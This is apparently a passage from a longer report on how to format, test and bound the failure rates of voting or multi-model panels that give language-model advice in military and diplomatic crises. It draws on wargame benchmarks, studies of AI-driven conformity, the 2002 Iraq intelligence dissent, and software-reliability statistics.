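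Reasons can sway moral judgements too. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered alone. Some joined a video call with six actors posing as participants and answered after four of them. Others first heard recordings presented as an AI's answers. On most dilemmas, the actors and the recordings gave answers that went against the usual moral view. A single AI voice that added a sentence or two of reasoning influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than an AI that gave answers without reasons.

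*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that several AI agents in a discussion shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. Printing all 11 arguments for a threat could therefore put pressure on the person who decides that giving only the number would not. For a nuclear option, the report can give the count and the assumption behind it without reproducing the model's most persuasive case.

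None of these experiments used a military or diplomatic crisis, and many of the participants were online workers. Commanders have more training and more at stake, but less time, so the effects could be much larger or smaller for them.

### Advocates, real and assigned

Governments have long had to choose between giving a leader one agreed recommendation and letting the leader hear the competing arguments. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed a managed debate in which the leader ensures that someone speaks for each serious option, makes up for differences in advocates' resources, and watches for failures in the process. A voting report can follow the same principles by giving each option equal space and recording when no answer included an argument for restraint.

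Destler (1972) criticised the proposal in the same journal, and George's *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972) cited occasions when the approach seemed to have helped, including Indochina in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis, though favourable cases can't show how often it works. Moens tested the idea against the Carter administration and concluded that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had shifted from brokering other people's views to advocating his own. The person who presents the options may favour one of them, and a chair model that drops minority views creates the same problem.

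Another approach is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, concludes that this gives some protection against conformity but is hard to put into practice. One difficulty is that everyone knows the advocate was told to disagree.

Dissent written by a machine can be even easier to dismiss. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this in groups of senior and junior members. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised, but seniors often discounted what it wrote. In another version, the AI paraphrased objections that juniors had sent it privately and mixed them with its own. Juniors then wrote more, but felt less influential and less safe speaking up. *Rethinking AI-Mediated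 Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a companion paper, adds that juniors felt ignored even when the AI had passed on their views. Their objections seem to have carried less weight because they came from a machine. If a staff officer agrees with the minority on a model panel, the report should give that officer's name and reasons separately.

A model told to attack the majority's advice will object whether or not the advice is good, so the report should leave its objection out of the vote count. The nine answers for no escalation do show how the model responds to the prompt, because they came without that instruction. An assigned objection is still useful when every sample agrees, but the report should label it as assigned.

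### The Iraq dissent of 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) opens with the warning that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The same paragraph refers to an alternative view from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges to enrich uranium. According to the text quoted on the website 911plus, INR thought it far more likely that the tubes were for something else, probably artillery rockets.

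The classified estimate included the dissent and mentioned it on the first page. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, later said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration, according to The New York Times. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no revived nuclear programme. The dissent did not stop the invasion, and nobody can know whether a more prominent one would have changed the decision.

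The unclassified version gave the public even less to go on. Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that this version left out the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. It also removed expressions of judgement, so that "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons) became a statement of fact. A crisis report can lose its dissent in the same way each time someone shortens it for a more senior reader, so even the shortest version should include the counts and the minority's reason.

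A count of agencies would also have hidden part of the disagreement. The Energy Department disputed that the tubes were for centrifuges but, according to The New York Times, largely agreed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The department would have counted as a vote for the majority's conclusion, even though it rejected a central piece of evidence for it. This is why the full report on the landing craft lists the assumptions as well as the recommendations.

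Decision-makers may not take a dissent seriously just because it is printed. An organisation can also require the decision-maker, or a deputy, to write a sentence explaining why they reject the minority's strongest reason. That sentence may be perfunctory, but it at least shows that someone has read the objection.

### Time pressure, convenient choices and misread percentages

A commander with minutes to decide may not want a table of disagreements. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) interviewed users of decision support for medical emergencies. Some found risk levels hard to interpret and preferred an explicit recommendation. They also wanted to be able to overrule it, and worried about legal trouble if the records showed that they had. A crisis report can serve both wishes by putting the winning option and its vote count on the first line, with the other options and their counts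 below. A recorded 11–9–5 split would also make it easier to defend rejecting the winner.

A more serious objection is that a list of options lets leaders pick what they already wanted. A leader inclined towards a nuclear threat could point to the five answers that recommended one. A single recommendation makes this harder, although a determined leader can reword the question until the preferred answer wins. The full count at least shows that 20 of the 25 answers chose something else. An option that fell short of its required threshold should also appear as a warning, not a recommendation. This may reduce the risk, discussed earlier, that an extreme option makes a less extreme one look moderate.

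Leaders can also write down their own judgement before they see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements gives more accurate results than letting people see the AI's advice first. Accuracy is hard to define for crisis advice, but the note would show whether the leader learned something from the report or only found support in it for what they already thought.

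Percentages can also mislead, because "44% for a conventional threat" is easy to read as a 44% chance that the threat is right. "90%" would be even more misleading, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that strong agreement is a poor guide to correctness. "11 of 25 answers" is safer and also shows how small the sample is. Five nuclear threats in 25 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

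### A minimum report

The essentials fit on half a page. For the landing craft example, with no refusals or invalid answers, the report could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options and counts | Threaten conventional force 11, no escalation 9, threaten nuclear force 5. Counts show how often the model gave each answer, not the chance that it is right. |
| Membership | One model, one wording of the prompt, 25 samples. Treat as one source. |
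| Strongest minority reason | If the craft are there for an exercise, a threat could provoke an attack that nobody planned. |
| Catastrophic options raised | Nuclear threat in 5 answers, assuming that reinforcements are two weeks away. Nuclear use in none. |
| What would change the result | Two votes moving from the conventional threat to no escalation. Evidence of an exercise could move more. Other wordings not tried. |

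Software can fill in the counts and the membership, but a staff officer should choose the strongest minority reason from the original answers. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping any minority warning of a serious risk visible, even when the system presents a single reconciled answer.

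## Testing a voting or panel system before anyone relies on it

A limited literature search found no published trial of voting, a mixed panel or a consensus filter on military or diplomatic crisis scenarios. One may exist, but for now a builder should assume that these methods are unproven for crisis advice. The accuracy gains described so far come from mathematics, science, law and other subjects with answer keys.

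Two of the nearest studies collected repeated answers but reported no vote. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and colleagues, measured how much the answers differed, and Jensen and colleagues collected five answers per prompt. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reports 500 trials in which two models exchanged three rounds of messages, either as equals or with one as a vice-president who decided alone. However, the models were allocating resources, and "escalation" meant commitment to a past decision, not military force.

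Testers could use the benchmark's public data, which includes up to 40 saved answers for each escalation prompt, for a first trial of different five-model panels and agreement rules without new model calls. They couldn't use it to test how a 101-sample vote or a panel writing free text would behave.

### Rules that come before the answers

Before the test, the builder should write down the options, the panel's members, the number of samples, the agreement thresholds, which options count as catastrophic, how to handle ties and refusals, and the pass mark. If someone instead tries twenty useless rules on the saved answers, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

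Bahuguna registered the analysis in advance and confirmed how often voting lowered accuracy on 151 held-out questions. A crisis test should also hold back whole scenarios, because rewording a scenario the builder has already studied doesn't make it new.

The system should save every individual answer, along with the exact prompt, option order, temperature and model version. Without these, nobody can recount the votes under another rule or find out which member caused a bad result.

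In a simulation, testers also need to record the model's choices separately from the game's outcomes, because a log of outcomes alone can make it look as if the model chose something it didn't. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice without choosing it. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated both to all-out war.

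### What to compare the system with

A low rate of catastrophic advice means little without a comparison, since a single answer from one of the members might have done as well. Each of these comparisons answers a different question:

| Compare the system with | To find out |
|---|---|
| One sample at the same temperature | Whether combining answers helps |
| One answer at a low temperature | Whether the vote is worth its extra calls |
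| The best single model | Whether the panel is worth having |
| A vote by the best single model, with as many calls as the panel | Whether different models add anything that more samples wouldn't |

A test of a voting system needs more than one comparison, as a clinical study shows. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared one deterministic answer with a vote among answers sampled at temperature 0.7 (20 for most models). It scored the vote for safety as well as correctness, and a crisis test should do the same. But the sampling and the number of answers changed together, so either could explain a difference in scores. Scoring one of the 20 samples, picked at random, would separate the two effects without generating more answers.

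The best single model is harder to identify without an answer key, but experts can mark in advance the options they consider unacceptable in each scenario. Inaction must be one of those options in some scenarios, or a system that always recommends holding fire will get a perfect score. The tester should pick the best model on one set of scenarios and compare it with the panel on another, so that a lucky run on the first set doesn't inflate the model's score in the comparison.

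Tests of a consensus filter should report the rate of catastrophic advice both per request and per released answer. Suppose a single sample gives catastrophic advice in 10 of 1,000 requests, and a filter withholds 900 answers and releases 100, of which 3 are catastrophic. The rate per request falls from 1% to 0.3%, but the rate per released answer rises from 1% to 3%. An officer who receives advice through this filter therefore has more reason to distrust that advice than one who asked the model directly.

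### One input, many voters

Scale AI recommends varying the acting state (the country that the model advises), the framing and the context, and reporting each scenario as well as the average. The benchmark's results for two acting states show why this matters for a panel:

| Model | Nuclear-option rate, advising the United States | Nuclear-option rate, advising North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8.2% | 13.8% |
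| DeepSeek | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| ERNIE | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemini | 9.9% | 33.2% |
| GLM | 12.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT | 9.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama | 5.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen | 12.1% | 33.2% |
| All models | 9.6% | 31.1% |

The rate is higher for North Korea in every row. Suppose Gemini, GPT and Qwen form a panel, each votes once, and each gives nuclear advice at its average rate for each country, independently of the others. At least two of the three would choose a nuclear option 3% of the time for the United States and 24% of the time for North Korea. The panel's rate is about eight times as high for North Korea, although the members' own rates only roughly triple. A test with equal numbers of prompts for the two countries would give an average of 14%, which is well above the panel's rate for the United States and well below its rate for North Korea.

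Some of this gap between countries may reflect sound strategic advice. In a small review of written answers, Jensen and colleagues found that a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The tester's job is to show such differences to experts, who have to judge whether they reflect real doctrine.

Arms control is an even starker case, because all eight models declined to cooperate in every valid answer when advising South Korea. The result may come from very few scenarios, because the benchmark didn't put every country into every scenario. Even so, a unanimity rule would have released that advice every time and shown users a perfect agreement score.

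The objective written into a prompt may also sway all the voters. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

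League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. The results suggest that their game differed from Payne's, because at his 95% rate of tactical nuclear use, three games in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. But there were too few runs to show why. League and Dawson's players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of picking from a menu, and the two acknowledge that they don't know which change mattered. Others blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence.

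One proposed test uses a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model version, varying the goals and the type of move separately. With 300 runs, 75 for each combination, each factor would have 150 runs at each of its two settings, enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points most of the time. A builder could add voting as a third factor, but the voting system would need its own games. A single-question test can use the same saved answers for both the single sample and the vote, but in a game the winning move changes the next prompt, so the two systems soon face different crises.

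Tests also need to vary the wording of the prompt, because when a vote is nearly tied, a small difference can reverse the recommendation. They need to cover different stages of the crisis too. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, models gave more consistent answers after a specific incident than at the start of the crisis, perhaps because the incident left fewer sensible responses. Testing only later incidents would therefore overstate the system's consistency.

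Advice should change when important facts about a crisis change. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of the state of the game. A vote among such players would be unanimous but useless, because their choice wouldn't depend on the situation. A test that includes a famous crisis should also include versions with different facts, such as a weaker army or an open offer of talks, and check that the recommendation changes with them.

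The final test must use the whole system as officers will use it, including its documents, tools and standing instructions. Any of these could change the answers, and all the voters would probably receive the same documents, tools and instructions.

### How many trials

One trial is one complete use of the system, from the prompt through all the votes to the output. If $n$ independent trials produce no catastrophic recommendation, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

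$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials without a failure | Model calls, 5 voters | Model calls, 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 150 | 750 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 750,000 |

Earlier wargame studies were much smaller. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) ran ten simulations for each combination of model and scenario. It reported rare, severe actions and warned that these might be unacceptable in the real world. Even if none had occurred in ten simulations, the 95% upper bound on their rate would have been 26% per simulation. Ten simulations include 1,120 daily turns, with eight nations each acting over 14 days, but these aren't independent trials because each nation reacts to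 the others.

The 15,000 calls in the third row are feasible, at about 4% of the benchmark's total. Finding 3,000 independent scenarios is much harder, since the benchmark has only 76 on escalation. Running each one 40 times would give 3,040 trials, but repeats provide little evidence about how a system would handle a new crisis. If the system either always fails on a scenario or never does, the repeats add nothing. A test with no failures would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3.9% of scenarios, because only 76 cases are independent.

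Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario, rather than the answer, as the unit of analysis. They calculate the answer distribution within each scenario, average across scenarios with equal weight, and resample whole scenarios to estimate the uncertainty. Anyone testing a voting system should do the same. If the budget covers a fixed number of calls, adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding repeats, though a few repeats are still needed to tell scattered errors from concentrated ones.

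Even if the scenarios are independent, the bound holds only for crises like those in the test. If no scenario includes a cyberattack on a hospital network during a missile alert, 3,000 trials without a failure give officials little evidence of how the system would handle such an attack.

Comparing two systems' failure rates can take more trials than putting an upper bound on one system's rate. A tester needs about 770 independent trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that voting cut the failure rate from 3% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 trials of each. Running both systems on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers, but not enough to make very rare failures easy to compare.

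Repeating the test until the system passes also defeats the test's purpose. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it gets five attempts at those 3,000 trials, its chance of passing at least once rises to 23%, so testers must report every attempt.

### When a model changes

The evidence applies only to the versions tested. If each of five members changes four times a year, retesting the whole panel after every change would take 15,000 calls per change, or 300,000 a year. When members answer separately, the builder can run only the changed model and combine its new answers with the others' saved ones, which takes 3,000 calls per change. If the members debate, the builder has to rerun the whole panel, because one member's answer affects the rest.

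The builder also needs to know when a model has changed. The version names recorded for the benchmark include a date for Claude but not for GPT or Gemini, and a provider could change the model behind an undated name. League and Dawson suggest storing models locally, though this means losing access to the newest ones. A builder who uses a hosted service can run a small fixed set of prompts every week and repeat the full test if the answers change.

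### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Officials may want a failure rate much lower than one in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined what it would take to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

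They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. A builder who rewrites the prompt after every bad recommendation faces a similar problem, because the remaining failures get rarer and therefore harder to find.

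The other shortcut is to calculate the reliability of a vote from the reliability of its members. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million and receive one input per second. If they fail independently, a majority vote has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing during an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%, so the tester must measure how often two programs fail together. Joint failures must be as rare as failures of the whole system are required to be, so measuring them would take as impossibly long as testing the whole system.

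A long test with no joint failures doesn't prove that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. They would then underestimate the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

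A short test of a language-model panel can miss failures caused by shared weaknesses. If three models each give catastrophic advice in 1% of scenarios and do so independently, a two-of-three vote fails in 0.03% of scenarios. Suppose shared weaknesses raise the vote's true failure rate to 0.1%. A test of 300 independent scenarios would still have a 74% chance of showing no failed vote, in which case the builder would keep quoting the 0.03% figure.

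Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with programs, such as aircraft software, that handle many inputs every second. They also calculate that a system that receives one input a month could reach the same target in 16 days if tested at ten inputs a second. A crisis adviser is closer to this slower system, so computing time may not be the obstacle. But the 16-day test would require about 14 million inputs, and nobody can write that many independent crises or judge whether the advice in each was acceptable.

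Safety engineers still use statistical tests to support more modest reliability claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing for the most critical class of software, but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For crisis advice, a builder can reasonably claim an upper bound of 1%, or perhaps 0.1%, on the failure rate for a described set of scenarios. A claim of one in a million would depend on assumptions about independence that no feasible test could check.

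### Results that should fail the system

Officials should set the pass mark according to the harm at stake. Whatever mark they choose, any of these results should fail the system:

- It releases a catastrophic recommendation that the experts had marked as unacceptable, even once. One failure in 3,000 trials may be compatible with a low rate, but someone has to explain it before the system goes into use.
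- It does no better than one low-temperature answer or the best single model. The vote then adds cost and an appearance of agreement.
- Its average improves while the failure rate rises for one scenario, acting state or objective, and the builder can't exclude those cases from its use.
- Wordings that the experts consider equivalent produce opposite recommendations, each with a large vote share.
- A filter reaches its target by abstaining in scenarios where the experts had marked delay as unacceptable.
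- The saved answers don't reproduce the recommendation under the rules fixed in advance.

A system also fails when the test has too few independent scenarios to support the claimed rate, even if the system passed every trial. The builder can then gather more scenarios or make a weaker claim.

If most voters share a failure, the builder has to change the models or the instructions, or not use the system for that kind of crisis. The next test needs new scenarios, because the builder may have corrected the system only for the old ones.
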